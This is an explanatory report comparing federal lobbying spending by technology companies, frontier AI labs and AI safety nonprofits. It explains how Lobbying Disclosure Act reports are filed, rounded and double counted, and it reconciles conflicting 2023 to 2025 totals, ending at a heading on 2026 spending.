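# AI Safety Lobbying and Technology Industry Lobbying: How the Spending Compares

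## Who is being compared?

Technology companies and AI safety groups both lobby the US government over how to regulate artificial intelligence, and each side complains about the other's money. Safety advocates argue that industry spending drowns them out. "All of the money is on the side of no regulation," Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in October 2026 in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Their opponents argue that a few billionaires fund a lobby of AI doomsayers. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, called this lobby the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed it for public distrust of AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

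Both sides can cite true figures because they count different money. Steinhauser was referring to what AI companies pay lobbyists and give to political campaigns. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced what wealthy donors have given to study or reduce "existential risk" from AI. Her map of the recipients includes university labs and blogs as well as groups that send people into Senate offices. A large company's lobbying bill can also cover taxes, antitrust and trade along with AI. So neither figure measures the money each side spends persuading Congress about AI safety, though most people assume it does.

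### How AI became a lobbying subject

Few lobbyists worked on AI before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus who now leads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, recalled getting AI briefings "before it was cool." The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, according to the Associated Press story *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* (ABC News, 2024).

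That first year favoured people who wanted rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed-door "AI Insight Forum" with technology executives, researchers and senators. None of these efforts led to a law. By 2024, ABC News reported, most industry lobbyists were trying to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States did not need to copy the European Union's AI Act.

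The argument then moved to the AI laws that states had begun to pass. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing those laws for ten years. The provision was removed from their tax-and-spending bill at the last minute, after Senate Republicans objected. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws instead. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress said that by then anyone who had lobbied on technology had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

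The subject has grown since then. POGO cited a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

### Lobbyists, nonprofits and super PACs

Lobbying is paid work to influence what legislators and officials decide. It includes meeting them or their staff and preparing for those meetings. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires paid federal lobbyists and their employers to register and report every quarter if they exceed certain thresholds.

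An organisation can lobby through its own employees (in-house lobbying) or hire an outside firm. Big companies do both. Meta has a large in-house team and also pays Jeffries Strategies, a small firm whose founder once worked for Google and for the House Judiciary Committee. Safety donors also hire outside firms. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund uses Kyle House Group, according to Legis1.

Most safety groups are nonprofits, and how freely they can lobby depends on their tax status. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in exchange it may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for or against candidates. Gifts to a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, are not deductible, but the group may lobby without limit. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity, and it need not tell the public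 who its donors are. Critics call such groups "dark money" when they spend on elections. Many advocacy organisations run one of each, a charity for research and an "action fund" for lobbying.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but it may not give them money or coordinate with them, and it must disclose its donors. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) describes how political networks often pair a super PAC with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and both sides of the AI fight have done this. Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, has a nonprofit partner called Build American AI. On the AI safety side, the nonprofit, Public First Action, came first, and it has three super PACs: one that supports Democrats, one that supports Republicans and one that is bipartisan.

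### The companies and their investors

"Big Tech" here means Meta, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Apple. These companies mostly want the same things from Congress as other large companies. Hillier lists less liability, lighter regulation, friendlier taxes and cheaper access to chips and foreign talent. On AI, the major firms favour "preemption", a single federal standard that would override state laws. Meta has gone further than most by setting up its own super PACs, partly to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

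Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, has a narrower interest in export rules. In late 2025 it won the administration's approval to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped language from the annual defence bill that would have restricted such sales. Critics in both parties are still trying to stop the sales.

The next group is investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) employs outside lobbyists, and its founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls this camp the "Tech Right" and summarizes its view that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' efforts.

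Trade associations lobby for many companies. The Software Alliance represents Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, among others, and Chamber of Progress counts OpenAI and Apple among its partners. OpenAI therefore reaches Congress through both associations and through DLA Piper, which lists it as a client.

The frontier labs, which build the most capable models, are the hardest to classify. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and that the government be able to block a model's training or release. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) treats these statements as companies begging for regulation, and quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, saying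 "there is no path forward without regulation." Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that are affordable for giants but not for start-ups.

Public statements are a weak guide to what a company's lobbyists ask for, though. In September 2026, the labs' leaders also seemed to agree, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic and the safety groups distrusted those talks because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. Brockman had been one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that he later withdrew a second donation, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Some of the staff who revolted were donating to the other side.

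Even Leading the Future does not oppose every rule. It supported New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety practices of frontier developers, after the governor obtained weaker reporting requirements and changes to the penalties. It also spent heavily against Alex Bores, the state legislator who pushed for the stronger version. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) concluded from cases like this that "pro" and "anti" regulation are poor labels for the two big networks, and that they differ most over preemption.

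### The safety groups and their donors

In this comparison, an AI safety group is a nonprofit whose main policy aim is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Washington has few such groups, and Leicht, in *The Flood*, counts "only a handful of advocacy organisations". The Washington groups include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI Action, and Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The Secure AI Project works in state legislatures.

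Broadly, these groups want binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models. Most defend state laws when there is no equivalent federal law. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, has said he could accept preemption as part of a "comprehensive federal approach".

It is not always clear which organisations count as AI safety groups. Some want strict rules on AI mainly because of concerns such as bias, jobs or corporate power, which have little to do with catastrophe. Curi calls Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, an AI safety group, while Gage puts it among the "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls the technology. Some researchers who study present-day harms are openly hostile to the safety groups. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that the focus on existential danger would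 steer lawmakers away from the harms that AI already causes.

Much of the safety groups' money comes from a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to The Next Web. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its funds. Roytburg names other donors whom Weiss-Blatt identified: Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's giving ended when his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. Staff at the AI labs have recently become donors too.

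Many of these people belong to, or are close to, effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It grew out of a pledge to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities, which two Oxford philosophers started in 2009. Some of its members came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the best uses of money, and many went to work at the labs.

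The two camps overlap as a result. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic (he has said any returns will go to philanthropy), and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017. Anthropic is a frontier lab with its own lobbyists and also the largest known donor to Public First Action. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic's political giving with that of OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders as "Big AI" spending, while Gage counts Anthropic's gifts on the safety side. Both choices are defensible, but the totals for both sides depend on which one is used. Anthropic's mixed position also makes Steinhauser's "all of the money" too strong, even if the general direction is right.

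### Why "who pays you?" matters

Most lobbying happens in meetings with staff, and much of it looks like teaching. Lobbyists bring slides and briefing papers, suggest how a bill should define a technical term, and sometimes supply draft text. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance told the Associated Press that lobbyists working on AI are "pushing on an open door" because members of Congress want to learn. Varun Krovi, then the lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the same method. He said that offering to answer technical questions builds trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill."

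The companies start with an advantage because they do the most advanced research and know things that outsiders do not. Academics also complain that members of Congress would rather hear from a famous company than from an impartial expert. Many of the companies' lobbyists used to work in the offices they now visit. According to Hillier, 73% of Meta's in-house lobbying team are former Capitol Hill staff.

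A staffer who cannot check a technical claim has to judge the person making it, and asking who pays that person is a quick way to do so. Staffers already know that a Meta lobbyist represents Meta's interests, and can discount the claim accordingly. A nonprofit's main asset is the impression that it has nothing to gain, so a story about its donors can do it more damage, even if the sums are smaller. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". The commenter was not neutral, but the difference in treatment is largely real.

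The best-known case appears in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which described fellows who worked on technology policy in Senate offices but were paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. Federal law allows such arrangements, and other organisations fund fellows too. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not choose which offices its fellows joined. The offices seemed less troubled than the ethics experts, since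 the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time.

Undisclosed funding makes this question harder to answer. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that two of the Secure AI Project's leaders had come from Open Philanthropy and that the group did not disclose its donors. A spokesman replied that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails on AI, which may be true but does not address the group's funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made a similar complaint about Public First Action from a friendlier position, noting that Leading the Future, as a super PAC, does name its donors.

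By 2026 the question had become part of political attacks. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a memo circulated in the White House in September described effective altruism as a fringe movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of its founders. Amodei has said he is not a member. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets such attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI risk before they lead to legislation. Who funds a warning is no evidence that it is false, just as a company's profits are no evidence that its engineers are wrong about how a model works. But a staffer with half an hour to study an unfamiliar subject may learn little more than who the funder is.

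## What does a federal lobbying report measure?

Nearly every dollar figure for federal lobbying comes from the LD-2, the report that lobbying firms and organisations with in-house lobbyists file each quarter under the LDA. Each report gives the filer's estimate of what it earned from or spent on federal lobbying that quarter, whatever the subject. The reports are public, but the form has no line for "AI lobbying", so anyone who wants a total has to decide which reports to add together and how much of each to count.

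### One report, line by line

On 17 October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that favours stronger rules for AI, filed its LD-2 report for July to September. The top of the form lists the filer (the "registrant") and the client. Here they are the same because the group's own employees lobbied for it. An outside firm would have filed its own report, naming itself as registrant and the group as client.

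A lobbying firm enters its income from the client on line 12, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists enters its expenses on line 13. The group entered expenses of $230,000, the only dollar figure in the report. On line 14 it chose "Method A", one of three accounting methods.

Lines 15 and 16 describe the work. Line 15 takes a three-letter code for a general issue area, and the filer completes a separate page for each code. The group used CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology) and BUD (budget and appropriations). Line 16 is free text, and on both the CPI and SCI pages the group wrote "Issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies." On the BUD page it mentioned AI and the 2025 spending bills for the Commerce and Justice departments.

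Line 17 lists the bodies the lobbyists contacted. The group listed the House and the Senate but no federal agency. Line 18 names the lobbyists and certain government posts they have held in the past 20 years. The group named two people with long experience in Washington. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee.

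The remaining lines cover foreign interests, affiliated organisations and lobbyists' criminal convictions, and the group declared none. The line for affiliated organisations comes closest to covering donors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a filer generally has to name another organisation only if that organisation gives more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and also helps to plan, supervise or control it. A foundation that pays for a group's lobbying but leaves the decisions to the group does not appear on the form.

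The form also doesn't show which legislators or staffers the lobbyists met, or what they asked for. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, is much more specific than "responsible governance". It names seven bills, including the annual defence bill, the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act, but doesn't show which of them the group supported.

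A long list of bills can also be misleading. A report that Nathan Parsons-Schwarz signed in July 2025 for another filer lists more than 20 measures, but many date from 2023 and 2024 and had expired when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. The filer had probably copied the list from earlier quarters. Under the guidance, filers should describe their issues well enough for the public to understand them from the report alone, but some write one vague sentence and others paste in long lists that include past work.

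### Who has to file

Whether an organisation files depends first on whether anyone there counts as a lobbyist. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby for a client, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on "lobbying activities" over any three-month period. The threshold is a fifth of all working time for an in-house employee, whose client is the employer, and a fifth of the hours spent on that one client for a hired consultant.

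A lobbying contact is a call, email or conversation meant to influence a member of Congress, a congressional staffer or a senior executive branch official. Talking to a career civil servant usually does not count. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research, planning and other background work done for use in them.

Even an organisation with a lobbyist can stay off the register if it spends very little. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* give these quarterly limits, which the House and Senate will next adjust for inflation in 2029:

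| Registration is required above | 2023–2024 | From 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbying: total expenses | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| Outside firm: income from one client | $3,000 | $3,500 |

Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) describes these amounts as low and the test for being a lobbyist as "relatively high", so the lobbyist test is more likely than the money thresholds to keep an organisation off the register.

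In an example from the House guidance, one lawyer at a firm spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and speaks to officials. Her colleague spends 25 percent of his time for the same client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, because she spends too little of her time lobbying and he makes no contacts, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however large the fee.

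Similarly, a safety researcher at a nonprofit who spends a tenth of her week briefing Senate staff is not a lobbyist under the law. If nobody else at her organisation qualifies, the cost of those briefings does not appear in any LD-2. A company with a large government affairs office is very unlikely to avoid reporting this way, so the rule probably leaves out a larger share of small organisations' lobbying, though the sums are small.

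Once one employee qualifies as a lobbyist, the organisation's reported expenses must cover the lobbying time of all its staff, including those who are not lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington for a single meeting with an official, the company must include the plane ticket, a share of the executive's salary, and the time of the research assistant who wrote the talking points. Neither person's name goes on the form. Dividing an organisation's expenses by its number of named lobbyists therefore does not give the cost of a lobbyist.

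### How filers arrive at the dollar figure

The law requires a "good faith estimate", and filers have a lot of freedom in how they make it. Under the guidance, an organisation may ask its professional staff to track the percentage of their time they spend on lobbying, then apply the average to its budget. It may also report the whole budget of its Washington office if it believes that this is close to the truth. Two companies that do identical work could therefore report quite different totals and both comply with the rules.

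Filers then round to the nearest $10,000. If the amount is below $5,000, they tick a box and give no figure. A firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, which overstates that income by about three-quarters. Four quarters of rounding can move a year's total by up to $20,000 in either direction, which hardly matters for a company that spends millions but can matter a good deal for a small group. Not every filer rounds. Legis1, for example, gives the Center for AI Policy's spending for the second quarter of 2025 as $74,165.

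In-house filers also choose among three definitions of lobbying. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. Method B, for charities, and Method C, for companies and trade associations, let filers reuse the total they calculate for tax purposes. Congress meant to spare filers a second calculation, but the tax definitions cover different things from the LDA's.

The largest difference is that the tax definitions include state lobbying and "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging members of the public to contact their representatives, while the LDA's definition leaves out both. A filer that uses the tax definitions may not subtract those costs. If two companies each spend $500,000 lobbying Congress and another $500,000 lobbying against a state AI bill, the company that uses Method A reports $500,000 and the company that uses Method C reports $1 million, and both figures go into tables of "federal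 lobbying".

A company that lobbies mainly in the executive branch, however, may report less under Method C than under Method A, because the tax definitions cover fewer officials in that branch. A filer must use one method for a whole calendar year but may switch the next January, so a sudden rise or fall between years may reflect only that change. Line 14 shows which method was used, so readers can check it before comparing two organisations or two years.

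Method A counts only part of what a company spends to influence policy. In one of the guidance's examples, a company hires one firm to help write a strategy for winning support for a new road, and another to place advertisements asking citizens to write to their representatives. The company must count the cost of the strategy but not the cost of the advertising space. Federal lobbying reports also omit much other spending that may shape policy, such as fellowships and research grants.

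### Counting the same money twice

An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include everything it pays to outside lobbying firms in its reported expenses. Each firm also reports that money as income, so adding the organisation's expenses to the firms' income counts those payments twice.

In an example from the House guidance, a trade association spends $10,000 on its own lobbying staff in a quarter and pays an outside firm $7,000, for a total lobbying cost of $17,000.

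| Report | Actual amount | Amount on the form, after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Association's expenses, including the firm's fee | $17,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's income from the association | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Both reports added together | $24,000 | $30,000 |

Adding the amounts in both reports gives $30,000, nearly twice what the association spent. Most of the error comes from double counting and the rest from rounding.

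The right figure for a client's lobbying spending is the client's expenses alone if it files its own report, or the sum of its outside firms' income from that client if it has no in-house lobbyists and files nothing. A careful count therefore requires checking which case applies to each client in each quarter.

Membership dues also cause double counting. A company that belongs to a trade association has to ask how much of its dues goes to lobbying and include that amount in its own reported expenses. The association then reports its lobbying spending, which is partly funded by the same dues. Microsoft belongs to The Software Alliance, so a total that includes both of them probably counts some of Microsoft's money twice.

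These mistakes are more likely to inflate the industry's total than the safety groups', because large companies usually combine in-house lobbyists with several firms and associations. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, used no outside firm, according to Legis1. A careless count therefore makes the gap look wider than it is, although double counting alone could not make the industry's total many times larger than the safety groups'.

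### One fee, many subjects

Even a perfect count of lobbying money would not show how much was spent on AI, because one fee can cover many issues. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* gives the example of a report that West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm, filed for Microsoft for the fourth quarter of 2024. Microsoft paid the firm $60,000. For that fee, three lobbyists worked on AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The report also lists antitrust policy and two patent bills.

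The report does not divide the $60,000 among these subjects. As Hillier points out, a reader cannot tell how hard the lobbyists pressed each one. AI might have taken up nearly all of their time or almost none.

The fee may not depend on the subjects. The firm also earned $60,000 from Microsoft in the first quarter of 2024, according to a copy of its report kept by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. The description of its work on emerging technologies begins in the same words, but that report also covers three bills on children and consumers online. This looks like a flat retainer. If so, Microsoft was paying to have the firm available, and the fee has no exact "AI part".

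The simplest way to handle bundling is to count the full amount of every report that mentions AI, which here gives $60,000. Congress.wiki's *Microsoft Corporation*, a page on an unofficial tracking site, instead divides each report's amount evenly among its issues, but the result depends on what counts as an issue. Dividing the fee among AI, cloud computing, privacy, Section 230, antitrust and patents gives AI $10,000, while dividing it among the three passages that Hillier quotes gives $20,000 to the one that includes AI. Nothing on the form supports either figure, and any estimate of a company's AI share must rest on a similar assumption.

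Searching the free text for keywords also has problems. Hillier found that "safety" can mean protecting children from harmful content as well as preventing an AI system from acting against its makers' intentions. Searches for federal preemption of state laws returned mostly reports from financial institutions, because few people lobbied on preemption of AI laws before mid-2025. A search without "antitrust" misses lobbying that probably concerns AI companies, but adding the term returns many reports that have nothing to do with AI.

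Safety groups' reports have a milder version of the same problem. In the first quarter of 2024 Chamber Hill Strategies earned $20,000 from ControlAI, a British group that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The firm pasted the same description under five issue codes, including defence and copyright. Splitting the fee evenly by code would assign a meaningless $4,000 to copyright. The four bills the firm gave as examples were all about deepfakes and digital likenesses, so although all of the money went on AI policy, perhaps little of it went on catastrophic risk. It is reasonable to count the whole amount as AI lobbying for most safety groups, but nobody can do that for Microsoft. The company reported $2.3 million in lobbying expenses in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and that total should already include West Front's $60,000.

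### How reliable are the reports?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), its staff drew 101 reports at random from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. They left out reports with no lobbying activity or with less than $5,000 in income or expenses. They then interviewed the filers and asked for documents to back up their reports.

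The dollar figures were the best documented. GAO estimates that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, and that the reported amount was off by $10,000 or more in only about 2 percent of those cases. Filers could document all their issue codes for 87 percent of reports and all their named lobbyists for 80 percent. The sample is small, so most of these estimates could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

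Filers did worst at disclosing lobbyists' earlier government posts. About 22 percent of reports may have omitted one, so counts of former officials that rely only on these reports are probably too low. Filers corrected nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

This is good evidence that most filers report the numbers in their own records, but weaker evidence that those numbers are right, particularly for in-house lobbying. A lobbying firm can produce an invoice for its fee, but a company's total may be based on its own guess about how its staff spent their time. The sample also included none of the Big Tech companies and no AI safety group. The most relevant filers in it were the chipmaker Intel and C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses.

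GAO did not look for people who should have registered but did not, because the law does not require it to. An organisation that wrongly decides that none of its staff are lobbyists would therefore never enter the sample. GAO also did not check whether the reports covered all the lobbying that took place.

Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. The House and Senate offices that receive the reports cannot punish anyone, so they refer missing filings to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, which emails, writes to and calls the filers. By December 2025 it had received 12,391 referrals for reports due over the previous ten years, including reports on political contributions, and the filers had since complied in about 46 percent of cases. Many of the remaining cases concern individual lobbyists who have left their firm. The office did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against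 a lobbyist under the Act in 2025.

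## How much have technology companies reported?

Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each reported spending between $9 million and $27 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from very little two years earlier. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so they are an upper limit on its disclosed AI lobbying.

### Big Tech

The political reform group Issue One lists 2025 totals by company in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, along with each company's percentage change since 2024, from which approximate 2024 totals can be calculated. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg for a second set of 2025 figures.

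| Company | 2024, from Issue One's percentages | 2025, Issue One | 2025, Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $24.3 million | $26.29 million | $26.29 million |
| Amazon | not counted | not counted | $17.89 million |
| Alphabet | about $14.8 million | $16.62 million | $13.10 million |
| Microsoft | about $10.3 million | $10.1 million | $9.36 million |

The two lists agree on Meta but differ by $3.5 million on Alphabet. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) explains that Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube. Alphabet's reports for the first quarter of 2026 totaled $4.13 million, whereas *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) put Google at $2.9 million. The $13.10 million figure therefore probably covers only Google's main report, and Issue One's figure is better for the whole group. Microsoft's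 smaller discrepancy may have a similar cause.

Meta's total was a record for the company, which first hired federal lobbyists in 2009. Nearly a third of it came in the first quarter. Meta spent $8 million that quarter and $5.8 million the next, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

Some websites date these totals to the wrong year. PowerMap (2026) lists Big Tech totals, including $26.29 million for Meta and $17.89 million for Amazon, as spending in 2024. But the quarterly amounts that Axios reported for Meta in 2025 add up to about $26.1 million, close enough to show that these totals are for 2025. The same table lists $1.76 million for OpenAI, which is the correct figure for 2024. Comparing its rows therefore means comparing Big Tech's spending in 2025 with OpenAI's in 2024, and OpenAI's spending rose by about 70% between those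 years.

### Nvidia, the frontier labs and the investors

In mid-2022 Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists at all.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about $0.60 million | $0.64 million | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | $2.99 million |
| Anthropic | $0.21 million (outside firms' fees) | about $0.79 million | $3.13 million |

The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, puts OpenAI's spending over the three years at $5.01 million, which matches the sum of the OpenAI row. OpenAI first hired federal lobbyists in November 2023, so its total for that year covers only a short period. Nvidia's 2023 figure is Issue One's running total minus Nvidia's spending in the next two years, and it may include a little spending from December 2022.

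Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, mostly in the second half. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported $620,000 for the second quarter and $1.9 million for the third. Nvidia was then campaigning for permission to sell AI chips to China.

The number of companies lobbying on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), which used data from the research group OpenSecrets. TechCrunch called this a 141% increase, but it is 41%.

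Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, its first quarter above $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives $1 million for the whole of 2025 because it counts only fees to outside lobbyists on AI-related reports and leaves out the firm's own staff. The Bloomberg figure was more than 220% higher than in 2024, which implies about $0.3 million for that year.

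Trade associations report far less than their largest members. TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Part of this spending is also counted in the members' own totals.

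### Why Anthropic's totals disagree

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, while PowerMap lists $280,000. But Issue One dates the company's first lobbying to March 2024, which would make the 2023 total zero.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) explains most of this difference. It took effect on 19 March 2024, and Anthropic filed no reports of its own before then, so the only record of its earlier lobbying is the income that outside firms reported. Issue One appears to start with the company's own reports, while the other two figures can only be outside fees. The remaining $70,000 difference probably depends on which firms' reports each count includes.

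Anthropic's 2024 spending is hard to total because the company began reporting its own lobbying late in the first quarter. The Washington Examiner gives $180,000 for that quarter, but Anthropic was registered for less than two weeks of it, so nearly all of that sum is probably outside fees. A total based only on Anthropic's own reports misses most of it. PowerMap lists $720,000 for the year. The $0.79 million in the table above is calculated from Legis1's breakdown of Anthropic's spending since March 2023, which shows $3.92 million in-house and $1.02 million paid to outside firms. The company's four quarterly reports for 2025, as listed by Legilist, add up to $3.13 million. Subtracting that from the in-house sum leaves about $0.79 million for 2024, provided Legis1's count runs to the end of 2025.

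After March 2024, the more common mistake is double counting. Anthropic reported $840,000 for the last quarter of 2025, which should already include what it paid outside firms. The Washington Examiner gives $1.1 million for the same quarter, apparently because it added those fees again. The Examiner's total of $5.1 million since 2023 has the same flaw, as does the $4.94 million from adding Legis1's two amounts.

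Only the fees from before Anthropic's first report should be added to its in-house spending. Those fees were $210,000 in 2023 and at most $180,000 in early 2024, so a more accurate total through the end of 2025 is between $4.1 million and $4.3 million. The correction is small compared with Meta's budget but large enough to matter when comparing Anthropic with a nonprofit.

### $71 million, $105 million or $130 million?

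Three totals for 2025 appear often in articles about AI lobbying, and they measure different things.

| Total | Whose lobbying | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Issue One, $71 million | Eight technology companies | All their federal lobbying, on any subject |
| Moore, more than $105 million | Eleven "Big Tech" companies | All their federal lobbying, on any subject |
| Bloomberg Government, nearly $130 million | Clients in every industry | Outside firms' fees on reports that mention AI or a related term |

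Issue One's eight companies are Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, ByteDance, Snap and X. The last three, which are better known for social media than for AI, account for about $10 million. ByteDance spent most of that while TikTok's future in the United States was uncertain. The list omits Amazon, the second-largest spender in Big Tech, as well as Apple and Anthropic, a leading AI lab.

*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), an article for the investigative site Sludge, does not name the eleven companies behind the larger figure. Adding the three missing companies to Issue One's list would make eleven. Apple spent $2.5 million in the third quarter and $2.7 million in the fourth, and at that rate the total for all eleven would be about $102 million. This is close to Moore's figure, but that could be a coincidence.

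Of the three totals, only Bloomberg Government's is meant to isolate AI, and it does so loosely. Its reporters searched for terms including "robotics", "internet of things", "autonomous vehicle" and "smart glasses" as well as "artificial intelligence". They counted the full fee on each matching report, even if it also covered other subjects. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told them that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because AI is now part of every client's business.

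The total also includes money spent against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, wants copyright protection from companies that train AI on music. ASCAP, a society of songwriters and publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. So the $130 million is the size of a market for lobbying services, not the AI industry's own spending.

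This figure leaves out all in-house reports, where the largest companies disclose their full spending. Adding the figure to either of the other totals would count some fees twice. It is more useful as a measure of growth. Lobbying firms earned $37.2 million from AI-related work in the fourth quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier. They have earned nearly $300 million from such work since the start of 2023.

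For the big companies' total lobbying, Moore's figure is the most inclusive and Issue One's is the easier to check.

### Spending in 2026

The largest companies' spending has changed little since mid-2025, while the AI labs' spending has grown quickly. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic cut back in the last quarter of 2025. They then set spending records in each of the next two quarters. The second-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except Amazon's, which comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

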